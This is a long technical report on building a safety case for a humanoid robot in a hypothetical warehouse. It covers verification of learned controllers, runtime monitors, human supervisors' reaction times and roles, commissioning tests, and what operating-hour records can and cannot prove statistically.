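Testing covers only the situations somebody tries. Formal verification tries to prove that a network never chooses a forbidden action for any input in a defined range, but current tools can do this only for small networks. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) gets around this limit by splitting the controller in two. A large model interprets images and instructions and sends a short list of numbers to a small network. The small network uses that list and simple measurements, such as laser distances, to choose the final action. The verifier checks only the small network, but it covers every list the large model could send, so the guarantee does not depend on the large model understanding the scene.

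In simulated indoor navigation, the verifier certified 78.9% of the possible inputs for one version and 91.2% for another that used an existing robot model. It allowed up to 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe. For the remaining inputs, a filter called a shield checked each action and replaced unsafe ones. The shield reduced collisions to zero, from 1.3% of runs for the first version and 2.7% for the second, but the second version's success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%.

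The team then tested the method on a real wheeled robot. Over 18 runs, its collision rate was zero with the shield and 27.8% without it, and it completed 61.1% of its tasks either way. This is encouraging, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%. The guarantee also covers only rules that simple sensors can check. A laser rangefinder can detect that something is close, but not that a worker is wearing the jacket under the gripper. In a separate simulation of a four-legged robot, Corsi and colleagues assumed that the walking controller would carry out each movement correctly, which for a humanoid would ignore the risk of falling.

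A runtime monitor checks the robot while it works. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, develops monitors that look for inconsistent behaviour or a lack of progress and need no examples of failure to learn from. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use a learned danger score that should not rise on average as long as the robot behaves as expected. Their monitor gathers evidence that it is rising, in the manner of a gambler who starts with a stake of 1:

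new evidence = old evidence × (1 + bet × change in danger score)

The monitor makes larger bets after a sustained rise, so the evidence grows quickly if the rise continues. An alarm threshold of 10 mathematically limits false alarms to 10% of runs, provided the score was valid to begin with.

The team tested the monitor on an arm running a learned policy on three tasks, such as opening a drawer. They introduced faults that included rotated commands and a steady push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the monitor and in 19 with it. Some of the remaining exits happened within 35 to 39 control steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm. To catch faults sooner, the team had lowered the alarm threshold at the start of each run. With the constant threshold of 10, the arm would have left the workspace in 40 runs. Lowering the threshold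 raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms to about 27% by their formula, but there were no alarms in the fault-free runs.

When the alarm sounded, the arm's joint brakes locked, which is sensible for an arm fixed to a table. A humanoid would instead have to halt and sit down, which takes about 4.5 seconds in the hypothetical warehouse.

False alarms also do more harm on a humanoid. If the robot moves 1,500 totes a day and the monitor treats each one as a run, a 10% limit on false alarms allows up to 150 needless stops a day. At that rate, even if the robot stayed upright in 99.9% of those stops, it would fall about once a week. The real number of false alarms may be far lower, but the operator would have to measure it, because the mathematical limit alone is too loose.

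The robot's action after an intervention can matter as much as the detection. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) reports that moving away from the hazard preserved much more task success than holding still. Making the smallest correction left considerably more danger, because the load stayed close to the limit. Safety margins that suited one load sometimes needed retuning for another.

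An assessor should also check which events a published collision rate includes. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) counted a collision in its simulated tests whenever a hazardous object was disturbed, even if the robot had not touched it. The robot had touched the object in 82% of these collisions without the safety filter and 48% with it, so the collision rate understates how much the filter reduced contact.

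### Counting the hazards that depend on learned software

Yang and colleagues propose a simple way to show how much of a safety case rests on a learned policy. The assessor takes the critical hazards in the hazard log and counts those with a barrier that works without the policy, such as an interlock or a separately enforced force limit:

coverage = critical hazards with an independent barrier / all critical hazards

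Seven of the eight hazards in the warehouse's log could kill someone. The table applies the measure to those seven and extends it to all learned software, assuming that both the person detector and the balance controller are learned. In the last column, the safety controller stops the arms when a certified scanner detects someone within reach, while the legs keep balancing.

| Hazard | With the fence | No fence, cameras only | No fence, with scanner |
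|---|---|---|---|
| Robot falls on a worker | Yes | No | No |
| Arm crushes a worker | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robot restarts during repairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Battery catches fire | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot loses contact with other systems | Yes | No | No |
| Intruder changes settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot mistakes a worker's jacket for a tote | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Coverage** | **7 of 7** | **3 of 7** | **5 of 7** |

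The table shows which hazards have evidence that may no longer be valid after somebody retrains the software. It also shows that buying a scanner would cover two more hazards, provided the maker can show that the robot stays upright when its arms stop suddenly while holding a full tote.

Yang and colleagues stress that coverage does not measure residual risk and should not serve as a pass mark, since a barrier is only as dependable as its sensors, timing and construction. Coverage can also mislead in a way particular to humanoids. If the maker replaced the learned balance controller with a conventional one, the last column would rise to seven out of seven, but the robot might fall just as often.

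For the fenced phase, the warehouse can leave learned software out of its safety claim. For the unfenced phase, the claim for detecting people should rely on the scanner wherever its certified range and field of view allow, and the cameras should only trigger additional stops. In the two rows that remain "No", the claim would still depend on learned balance, which no scanner or monitor can replace while the robot is on its feet.

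## What human supervisors can be relied on to do

Without the fence, the safety claim still depends on learned balance, and an obvious remedy is to put a person with a stop button near the robot. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 workshop where six British regulatory and assurance bodies listed the evidence they want, including guarantees that human operators can intervene when necessary. The writer of the safety case therefore has to establish who could intervene, what they would know at the time and whether they would be quick enough.

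### Five roles in the warehouse

At least five people in the hypothetical warehouse could claim to supervise the robot, but they see different things and have different powers. All the entries below are assumptions.

| Role | Sees | Can command | Answerable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor worker | The robot, when nearby and facing it | Emergency stop | Staying outside the fence and reporting anything odd |
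| Cell attendant | The enclosure, jam alarms and the robot's status | Emergency stop, entry and restart | Following the entry procedure and checking that the enclosure is empty |
| Remote operator | Camera feeds and fault messages from several robots | Pause, or sit down | Answering alerts and calling the attendant |
| Maintenance technician | The robot's insides, fault records and test readings | Isolation of power, and slow movement for testing | Making the robot safe to work on and recording every change |
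| Site safety manager | The hazard log, incident reports and drill results | Withdrawal of permission to operate | Keeping staffing, training and safeguards as the case describes them |

A camera may not show someone kneeling behind the conveyor, so the remote operator can't unlock the gate or restore power. Remote supervision is also hard to do well. *Attune* (2026) describes remote operators who spend long periods watching camera feeds continuously or waiting for alerts, and warns that a poor interface can draw their attention to the wrong thing.

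A remote operator can't replace the attendant either. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested a mobile humanoid nursing assistant with 20 people working in pairs, one remote and one on site. When an object was too large for the robot to grasp, only the person on site could move it. At the warehouse, a jammed tote or a fallen robot would also need someone on site.

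### A time budget for one intervention

If the robot starts walking towards someone, the attendant has to notice the movement, understand that it is dangerous, decide to act and press the stop button. The robot then has to respond.

Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, timed how quickly people stopped a robot arm that started unexpectedly. People who held the button and only had to watch took about 0.25 seconds. In a preliminary test with a smaller arm, people who were reading and had to reach for the button took 0.92 seconds, after waits of two to three minutes. Reaching accounted for about 0.31 seconds of that. They kept a hand on the arm and felt it move, which was generally faster than seeing it move, so an attendant who only watches would probably take longer.

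An American experiment produced similar reaction times. In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987), Helander, Karwan and Etherton had nine men stop a robot arm when it went past its target. The men took about 0.4 seconds when the arm moved at 15 cm/s and 0.25 seconds at 45 cm/s, probably because the faster movement was easier to see.

The volunteers in both experiments knew in advance which movement to look for and how to respond. A warehouse attendant has to tell a dangerous step from an ordinary one, so the second column below adds assumed times for understanding and deciding. The robot's 1.7 seconds is its assumed time to react and halt.

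| Stage | Attendant watching, button in hand | Attendant reading, button within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.25 s | 0.61 s |
| Understand | Already knows | 1.00 s (assumed) |
| Decide | Already decided | 0.50 s (assumed) |
| Press the button | Included above | 0.31 s |
| Robot reacts and halts | 1.70 s | 1.70 s |
| **Total** | **1.95 s** | **4.12 s** |

At 1.0 m/s, the robot would travel about 1.2 m before stopping in the first case and 3.4 m in the second, which is more than the width of a 10-foot enclosure. If the attendant has to walk to the button, the robot will travel further.

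These totals use average human times, but the safety case also has to cover slow responses. Helander and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which responses averaged 0.53 seconds, and a response two standard deviations slower took 1.42 seconds. Age made little difference in Fukaya's main test when people only had to monitor the arm. When they also did mental arithmetic, volunteers aged 64 to 75 averaged 0.44 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for those in their early twenties.

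A fall leaves even less time. In the rod model, the robot takes about 1.3 seconds to fall, and 0.7 seconds may pass before anyone notices. A bystander who then reacts in 0.25 seconds has 0.35 seconds left to move, enough to walk about 0.6 m, but the falling robot covers 1.81 m of floor. Pressing the stop button would not help, because a controlled stop requires balance, which the robot has already lost.

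The safety case should therefore give people no credit for preventing a fall, a blow from an arm or a dropped tote once the movement has begun. It also shouldn't rely on them to hear the danger coming. When Fukaya's volunteers had to detect the arm's starts by sound alone, in a room about as noisy as an office, they missed 30% from 0.5 m away and 50% from 1.5 m.

A safety case can rely on people for work they finish before the danger begins, such as drying the floor or taking a key into the enclosure. It can also rely on them to respond to problems that develop over minutes. For example, an attendant could take the robot out of service after it stumbles twice in one morning, or get everyone out after a battery alarm. People have time for these actions, but the safety case still needs evidence that they perform them reliably.

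### Staying alert and knowing when to help

People become less reliable when they watch something uneventful for a long time. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, which *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) defines as the probability of critical errors as time on the task increases. The usual explanation is that continuous concentration uses up attention, even when the task is simple. An attendant who watches a robot move 1,500 totes a day without trouble is in this position.

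A reliable robot can make people complacent, so they check it less. Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid's lifelike form encourages people to trust it too much and overestimate its intelligence.

Alerts can help when the supervisor's attention is elsewhere. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. The supervisors also had to check objects that the robot had identified in photographs. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with fixed-rule alerts and one with alerts from a learned policy.

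The learned policy cut the average number of alerts from 17 to 10.7 and increased the explored area from 596 to 678 square metres. People also reported a lower workload. Under the learned policy, 63% of alerts led to an intervention followed by measurable progress, compared with 47% under the fixed rules.

Recovery took an average of 14 seconds after an alert with the fixed rules and 11 with the learned policy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under the fixed rules, an alert also came only after a delay of at least 10 seconds, so the robot could be in trouble for 24 seconds before it recovered. That is acceptable for a robot stuck behind a rock but far too long for one about to hit somebody. The sessions were also too short to show how people respond in the seventh hour of a shift.

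Inexperienced supervisors may be confident without being much help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues showed 27 people a simulated robot exploring four tunnels and let each person redirect it once per tunnel. The 11 novices intervened earliest, but the robot did not cover significantly more area than it did alone. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices rated theirs 7.0 out of 10, experts 6.8 and people with intermediate experience 4.2.

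In one tunnel, the robot never got stuck but chose a long route it had already explored, and only a few people noticed and corrected it. Supervisors could just as easily miss a humanoid moving smoothly in the wrong direction. The study had only five experts and measured exploration, so it can't show how many injuries training would prevent. It suggests that every worker should be allowed to stop the warehouse robot but only trained staff should redirect it, since a new worker can stop it early without knowing how to fix the problem.

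### One person watching several robots

A remote operator becomes economical when looking after several robots, but average workloads can make this look easier than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the workload of one person helping ten robots from measurements of a single robot. In the most demanding of four tasks, the robot needed 42 seconds of help per 1,365 seconds of running time, so ten robots would keep the operator busy 31% of the time on average.

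A supervisor whose average workload seems comfortable may still have two robots needing help at once. If each of ten robots needs help about 3% of the time, independently of the others, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that when one calls, at least one of the other nine also needs help. A wireless fault could affect all ten at once. The paper notes that its averages do not limit how many alerts can occur together or how long a robot might wait.

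In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how people handle simultaneous requests. In a simulator, 23 people guided between one and four automated vehicles through roadworks, with 120 seconds to deal with all of them. As the number of vehicles rose, people missed more requests and left vehicles waiting longer. Their workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one vehicle to 9.5 with four.

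The controls also affected workload, which was 6.1 when people chose from suggested paths and 9.7 when they drew a path with the mouse. Colley and colleagues left out network delays, which would make real remote work harder. They also cite the view that it is unsafe to ask a remote person to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds, and that takeovers should be limited to vehicles that have pulled over or are travelling below 10 mph. A humanoid walks far more slowly than 10 mph, but it can still fall at low speed.

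The remote operator in the warehouse should choose from a few prepared commands, and every robot should be able to wait safely for an answer. If a waiting robot is sitting with its motors off and not blocking an exit, a slow answer only delays the work. The site operator should set the staffing limit from tests with simultaneous alerts and allow for breaks and absences. If the night shift has no trained attendant, the robot should not run.

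### Stopping, restarting and working inside

A stop button is less useful if people fear the consequences of pressing it. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which dancers moved with robot arms while other people held stop buttons. When an arm came close to a dancer's thigh, the person holding the button pressed it. She said afterwards that she had worried about interrupting the dancer and had not been sure she had pressed it properly.

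Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory to explain why such worries matter. In simplified form, the theory says how strong the signs of danger have to be before someone should stop the robot:

evidence needed = odds that the movement is harmless × cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed danger

Suppose there are 1,000 harmless odd movements for every dangerous one, and missing a dangerous one is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. These ratios cancel out, so a worker should press the button as soon as the movement looks more typical of danger than of normal work. If the worker expects a reprimand that makes a needless stop feel ten times as bad, they will wait until the movement looks ten times as typical of danger as of normal work. Management should therefore leave stops out of individual productivity targets and never discipline anyone for a stop made in good faith. It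 should also let people practise until they know how the button feels.

Restarting should take more deliberation than stopping. At the warehouse, neither releasing the stop button nor closing the gate should restart the robot. The attendant checks that the enclosure is empty and every key is back, then presses reset from outside, where the whole enclosure is visible.

Maintenance needs stricter rules because it puts people closest to the machine. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) cites Japanese and American findings that relatively few robot injuries happened during normal operation, and that the greatest risk came from programming, maintenance and adjustment within the arm's reach. The findings are old and concern fixed arms, but people also have to get close to a humanoid to service its joints and sensors.

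ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots* describes an employer that argued lockout (isolating a machine's energy and locking it off) was unnecessary. The employer said the robot arm could not move once someone had opened the interlocked gate, and that anyone inside would notice the gate closing before a restart. But a worker freeing a jammed robot arm tripped a light sensor, and the arm moved, struck the worker's arm and injected it with grease.

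NIOSH, the American institute for occupational safety research, recommends interlocked gates with a second safeguard, such as a light curtain or floor sensor, that stops the robot when someone crosses the barrier. These safeguards help while someone clears a jam, but they don't replace isolation during repairs. A humanoid carries its own battery, so unplugging the charging dock doesn't isolate it. The technician should first sit the robot down or support its weight, then disconnect the battery, lock it in the disconnected state and try to start the robot to confirm that it has no power. The technician should also secure springs and raised limbs because they can move without electrical power.

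When a test needs the power on, a technician who has to move a joint should move it slowly, with a stop button on the handheld control. In Collins's experiment with 12 men, moving a hand to such a button took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds, with the shortest times for a large button on the front. But noticing the problem can take much longer. At the common slow speed of 25 cm/s, an arm travels about 36 cm during a slow response of 1.42 seconds, so the technician's face should be further away than that.

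### Withdrawing permission to operate

The site safety manager may need to withdraw permission from a robot that appears to be working normally, for example because the maker has reported a defect in a batch of knee motors. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or hazard, since an action can be safe and still be unauthorised. He also points out that stopping halfway through an action can create a new risk, so engineers need to define approved exit states in advance.

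The warehouse robot's usual exit state is sitting with its motors off and its tote put down, the same state it adopts before the gate unlocks. If permission ends while it is placing a tote on the conveyor, it may finish placing that tote but not collect another. In the unfenced phase, a robot in front of an emergency exit should walk to a marked bay before sitting down, provided the way is clear. If its knees are reported defective, walking and sitting might both be unsafe, so the plan also needs an exit state that keeps people away until a technician can support the robot.

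Stopping the robot may not be enough. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes many driverless vehicle incidents in which emergency crews had to contact remote assistance or disable the vehicle by hand, which took time from more urgent work. The warehouse should have someone on site who can safely move a stopped robot.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points during tests and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. The record should include how long the command took to reach the motors, who approved the exit state and what permission the robot had throughout. The warehouse could run these tests in an otherwise empty enclosure, including withdrawing permission while the robot is turning, lifting or halfway through sitting down.

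### Training, consultation and the question of blame

Training should cover the dull parts of the job as well as emergencies. Fukaya notes that inspection managers mix defective items into a batch to keep inspectors ready for real ones. The warehouse could likewise stage unannounced, harmless faults, such as a false jam alarm or a missing key, and record what people do, because an attendant who passed a course a year ago may still miss such a fault during a night shift.

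The operator also needs to ask workers about the plan before the robot arrives, and again after they have worked with it. A cleaner might point out that pallets usually block the only stop button in the aisle. An agency worker might not believe the promise that nobody will be punished for pressing the button. Consulting them is only useful if their answers can change the layout or the staffing.

Critics of human oversight say its main effect is to put the blame on the nearest worker when a machine fails. An employer can buy a robot that falls in 1.3 seconds, give an attendant a button and write in the safety case that the attendant will prevent accidents. If someone is injured, investigators will find that the attendant did not press the button in time, and the safety case will make this look like the attendant's failure even though they had no real chance of preventing the injury.

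Fukaya explained that workplaces end up this way because designers automate whatever is easy and leave the rest to people, even tasks beyond human ability. He proposed first deciding what people can reasonably be responsible for, then requiring the machine to handle everything else, even if engineers have to develop new technology to do it. This is the strongest reply to the objection because it keeps useful human judgement without making workers responsible for impossible tasks.

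The hypothetical safety case can apply that principle to every sentence that begins "the attendant will". The sentence stays only if the attendant has the information, authority and time to do what it says, and drills show that attendants do it. "The attendant will check that every key is back" can meet these conditions. The case has to replace "The attendant will stop the robot if it starts to fall", which can't meet them, with an engineered safeguard and the name of the company responsible for it. An unfair manager could still blame the attendant after an accident, but the attendant could show that the safety case never relied on them to prevent it.

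## Evidence from tests and working hours

Much of the hypothetical safety case still rests on assumptions, including that the robot halts in 1.7 seconds, that the gate stays locked until the robot sits down, and that the fence holds the robot when it falls. Tests and working hours can replace these assumptions with measurements, but a long record without accidents is much weaker evidence of safety than most people expect.

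### Seven kinds of evidence

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for robot safety into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. A formal guarantee covers every case within a mathematical model. Statistical evidence gives an upper limit on how often something is likely to go wrong, and empirical evidence shows that a method worked in the situations tested.

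The table ranks seven sources of evidence by how directly they show what the warehouse robot does in its real job, starting with the least direct. Fault injection means causing faults on purpose.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The gate logic never unlocks the gate while the motors have power | Wiring that differs from the diagram |
| Simulation | The robot's response in thousands of states too dangerous to try | Differences between simulated and real floors, joints and loads |
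| Component tests | How often a switch or brake fails | Parts that work alone but not together |
| Fault injection | The response to faults that might take years to occur naturally | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Site commissioning tests | This robot, gate and floor work together today | Rare events and later wear |
| Supervised trial | How people really use the area | What people do when nobody is watching |
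| Operating record | How often things go wrong in the real job | Very rare events and the effects of later changes |

The best evidence depends on the claim, and it is not always the most direct. A model checker can examine every combination of signals that might unlock the gate, while ten years of use would not cover them all. But measuring how often the robot stumbles on the warehouse floor requires having it walk there.

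### How much a run of successes shows

Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of falling whenever it stops. Its chance of staying upright through 59 stops in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. If the robot does get through 59 stops, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that its chance of falling is below 5% per stop. The general formula for *n* independent tests without a failure is:

(1 − failure rate)ⁿ = 0.05, so failure rate ≈ 3/n

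Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The rule also works for hours, so after *n* event-free hours the upper bound is about 3/*n* events per hour.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a clean record would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the bound. Readers can easily mistake this for a 95% probability that the robot is safe enough.

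A short test series leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. In tests by Ding and colleagues, a G1 humanoid stayed upright through all twelve communication cuts, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

### A commissioning test plan

The integrator of the hypothetical warehouse would run the following tests on the robot as configured in configuration record 1, with the independent assessor watching. The procedures, numbers of repeats and pass criteria are assumed. The last two tests apply only to the unfenced phase.

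| Test | Procedure | Repeats | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Try the gate at every stage of the job, then try to restart the robot with a key missing | 60 of each | Gate opens only when the robot is sitting with its motors off, and the robot never restarts |
| Stopping with a full load | Trigger a stop at 1.0 m/s with a 22.7 kg tote, at different points in the stride and during turns | 60 | Robot halts within 1.7 s and 0.95 m, then sits with its motors off within another 3 s |
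| Lost communications | Cut the links to the gate, fleet software and remote stop button in turn, in 20 postures | 60 | Robot sits down by itself and does not restart when the signal returns |
| Pushes | Pull the robot with a padded strap from four directions, up to the maker's stated limit | 60 | No falls |
| Slippery patches | Walk, turn and stop on panels with a friction coefficient of 0.5, then on wet panels at 0.3 | 60 at each level | No falls at 0.5, and any fall at 0.3 stays inside the fence |
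| Lost power | Topple a dummy with the robot's mass and height, holding a full tote, against the fence, then cut a real robot's power | 10 dummy falls and 3 robot falls | Nothing crosses the fence, the gate stays locked and the battery does not overheat within 24 hours |
| Scanner | Move a leg-sized cylinder towards the robot from all sides | 60 | Scanner triggers a stop every time, at 6.48 m or further |
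| Person detection | 60 volunteers each approach five times: in low winter sun, at 200 lux, in dark clothing, carrying a tote, and bent over a trolley | 300 approaches | Robot detects everyone at 9.5 m or further |

The gate is tested first because it protects the people running the other tests. The power tests come near the end of the fenced programme because they can break the robot. A Digit 5 will cost about $200,000, according to Crowe, so most of the fall tests use the dummy. Carrying the tote, the dummy hits the fence with about 1,300 J of energy. The maker should supply a second robot of the same configuration for the three real falls, since a robot that has hit the floor no longer matches its record.

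The communications test should cover every link that carries a safety signal. Agility described on Business Wire a link that transmits emergency-stop signals and sensor feedback for Digit. Disconnecting the fleet software would not test that link.

The wet panels have a lenient pass criterion because the maker has not approved the robot for wet floors and the operator plans to keep the floor dry. The test checks that the fence still protects people if the floor gets wet anyway.

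For the detection trials, the robot hangs from a hoist at its walking height with its motors off, so that it can't hurt the volunteers. The integrator then repeats some approaches with the robot walking, because movement can blur the images, and with mannequins in place of the volunteers. If commissioning takes place in June, a lamp can imitate the low winter sun, but the integrator should repeat the test in December.

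For the stopping test, the slowest result matters more than the average. After 60 test stops, the integrator can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future stops under the same conditions will be no slower than the slowest measured. If the slowest took 1.8 seconds, the integrator would have to find the cause or increase the separation distance.

Any failure ends the series. The integrator finds the cause, fixes it, updates the configuration record and starts counting again from zero. Continuing the series could still meet the 5% bound, since 93 tests with one failure give the same bound as 59 with none, but it wouldn't explain why the robot fell.

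Sixty clean stops are enough to catch a badly wired gate or a common software fault, but they are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5%. At 1,200 jam-clearing stops a year, that rate would mean 60 falls. The maker should provide results from about 3,000 clean stops, which would lower the upper bound to 0.1%, or at most about one fall a year. At three minutes per stop, the testing would take 150 hours.

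The detection trials have a similar limit. If the 300 approaches are independent, the robot could still miss up to 1% of people, which is four a day at the assumed 20 approaches an hour. If it tends to miss the same people, the trials count as closer to 60 independent approaches, and it could miss up to 5%. The developers would need 60 million approaches without a miss to show by testing alone that the robot misses no more than one person in 20 million.

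### What 65,000 hours could show

Agility's Digit has the longest public record of paid humanoid work. Crowe reported in September 2026 that it had logged more than 65,000 operating hours. Agility said this record showed that Digit could operate safely and reliably in live production, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*.

If those hours included no dangerous events at all, the rule of three would give:

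3 / 65,000 hours ≈ 4.6 events per 100,000 hours

A robot that works 6,000 hours a year could then have a dangerous event about once every 3.6 years. This is a useful result for a new kind of machine, but it falls far short of one event per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d. To show that rate from experience, Agility would need 3 million event-free hours, which would take one robot about 410 years at 20 hours a day, every day.

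A fleet would accumulate the hours much faster. Crowe reported that Agility plans to deploy around 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027. Working 20 hours a day, they would log 3 million hours in about 188 days. But if the true rate were one dangerous event per 100,000 hours, workers would be exposed to about 30 in that time, while the company was still collecting the evidence.

The bound of 4.6 depends on several assumptions that the public record doesn't support. The most basic is that there were no falls, failed stops or injuries. Agility has published hours and totes but no counts of these events. A Digit did collapse while stacking boxes at a trade show, in a video that Agility shared and IEEE Spectrum described. If there had been 20 falls in the 65,000 hours, the upper bound on the rate of falls would be about 45 per 100,000 hours instead of 4.6. Agility may already know the actual incident rate,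 since Punto Informatico reports that Agility's fleet software tracks the average time between incidents.

The number of hours is also vague. Verdict's *Agility Robotics to merge with Churchill Capital Corp XI in $2.5bn deal* had already given "more than 65,000" in June, so the September figure was probably not a new count. Digit 4 runs for two hours for every hour it charges, so if the operating hours included charging, the robots would have run for only about 43,000 hours, and the bound would rise to 6.9.

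The hours may also come from a different robot than the one being assessed. Punto Informatico attributes them to earlier models, and Digit 5 has roughly twice Digit 4's mass and redesigned legs. Even if the hardware stays the same, a software update can mean that earlier evidence no longer applies. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests can support a reliability claim only for the software version tested.

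The fence makes the record even weaker evidence for unfenced work. In the hypothetical warehouse, someone is inside the enclosure for 20 minutes of every 20 working hours. If that proportion also held at Agility's customers, the 65,000 hours would include only about 1,080 with a person in the enclosure. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of nearly 280 injuries per 100,000 such hours. Even this bound would be weak evidence about a robot walking among people, because the warehouse robot's motors are off whenever someone is inside.

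Hours from different robots are not independent. Robots that share software can all fail after the same update, or when low winter sun reaches their cameras. Eight hundred robots working from April to September could log over 2 million hours without providing any evidence of how they perform in December. Failures can also cluster on a single robot. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a driverless car that makes a series of mistakes when conditions suddenly change.

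### Why 100,000 totes are not safety evidence

Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) presents the company's work at GXO as progress towards safe work alongside people. The tote count shows that Digit can keep walking and gripping for long periods, which is relevant because worn grippers or joints would also affect safety. However, the announcement gives no figures for falls, stops or close calls.

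Kim and colleagues warn against treating task success as direct evidence of safety, because a run that looks successful can hide unsafe behaviour. A robot can deliver a tote to the conveyor even though its elbow swung through the space where a worker's head would have been. Failing the task can also be the right outcome, as when a robot abandons a tote because someone has walked up to the robot.

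The reported accuracy of about 98% therefore doesn't mean the robot is 98% safe or that the other 2% of totes were dangerous. An engineer could even raise the accuracy by making the robot less likely to stop for people.

The number of totes is also too small to support a strong claim. Even if someone had checked all 100,000 movements and found none dangerous, the upper bound would be three dangerous movements per 100,000. The hypothetical robot moves 1,500 totes a day, or 450,000 in a 300-day year, so at that rate it could make 13 or 14 dangerous movements a year.

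### Combining hours with what is already known

An integrator who has analysed the gate lock and tested its parts knows more about it than its working hours alone would show. Bayesian inference can combine that knowledge with the record of working hours. The assessor gives a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior), then shifts probability towards the rates that fit the record best. When the record contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can rarely justify a probability for every possible rate.

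With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below one per million hours". Many different priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. For an event-free record, Zhao and colleagues proved that this prior puts all the probability on two rates. One is the engineering goal, and the other is effectively the limit that the assessor hopes to rule out. In hours, their result is approximately:

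confidence = A / (A + B)

A = prior confidence × e^(−goal × hours)

B = (1 − prior confidence) × e^(−limit × hours)

Suppose the claim is fewer than one dangerous event per 100,000 hours and the engineering goal is one per million. With 90% prior confidence that the robot meets the goal, the conservative method requires 83,000 event-free hours to reach 95% confidence in the claim. With only 10% prior confidence, it requires about 571,000. The rule of three requires 300,000. At 6,000 hours a year, one robot would take nearly 14 years to complete even the 83,000 hours.

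Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Their method requires 69 million with strong prior confidence and 476 million with weak.

The argument depends on the basis for the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved sound after long use. An assessor could justify high prior confidence in the lock because interlocked gates have that kind of history, but not in the robot's learned balance, because unfenced humanoids lack it. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many hours the robot runs without failure.

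High prior confidence can increase the amount of evidence needed after a failure. For a stricter limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, Zhao and colleagues calculated that a record with one death would need 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that initially treats all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. The conservative method needs more miles because it must allow for the possibility that a good car would almost never cause a death, in which case even one death is strong evidence that the car is not good.

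Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. A prior that is conservative about the failure rate may be too optimistic about the chance of getting through next year without a failure. They also cite results showing that small departures from independence between tests can change the assessment a lot. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation.

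With the same approach, an assessor can give partial credit for experience with an older version or at a different place. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the original version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs 19 million, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the original version needed, because the assessor no longer has strong independent grounds for believing that the car meets its goal.

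*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. Its example assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence added less and less.

When the fence is removed, people come closer and the robot has to stop for them more often, which gives it more chances to fall. The assessor therefore has no basis for assuming that unfenced work is at least as safe as fenced work, and the fenced hours can't support a claim about injuries without the fence. They can still support narrower claims about things the fence doesn't affect, such as battery temperature, as long as the robot and its workload stay the same.

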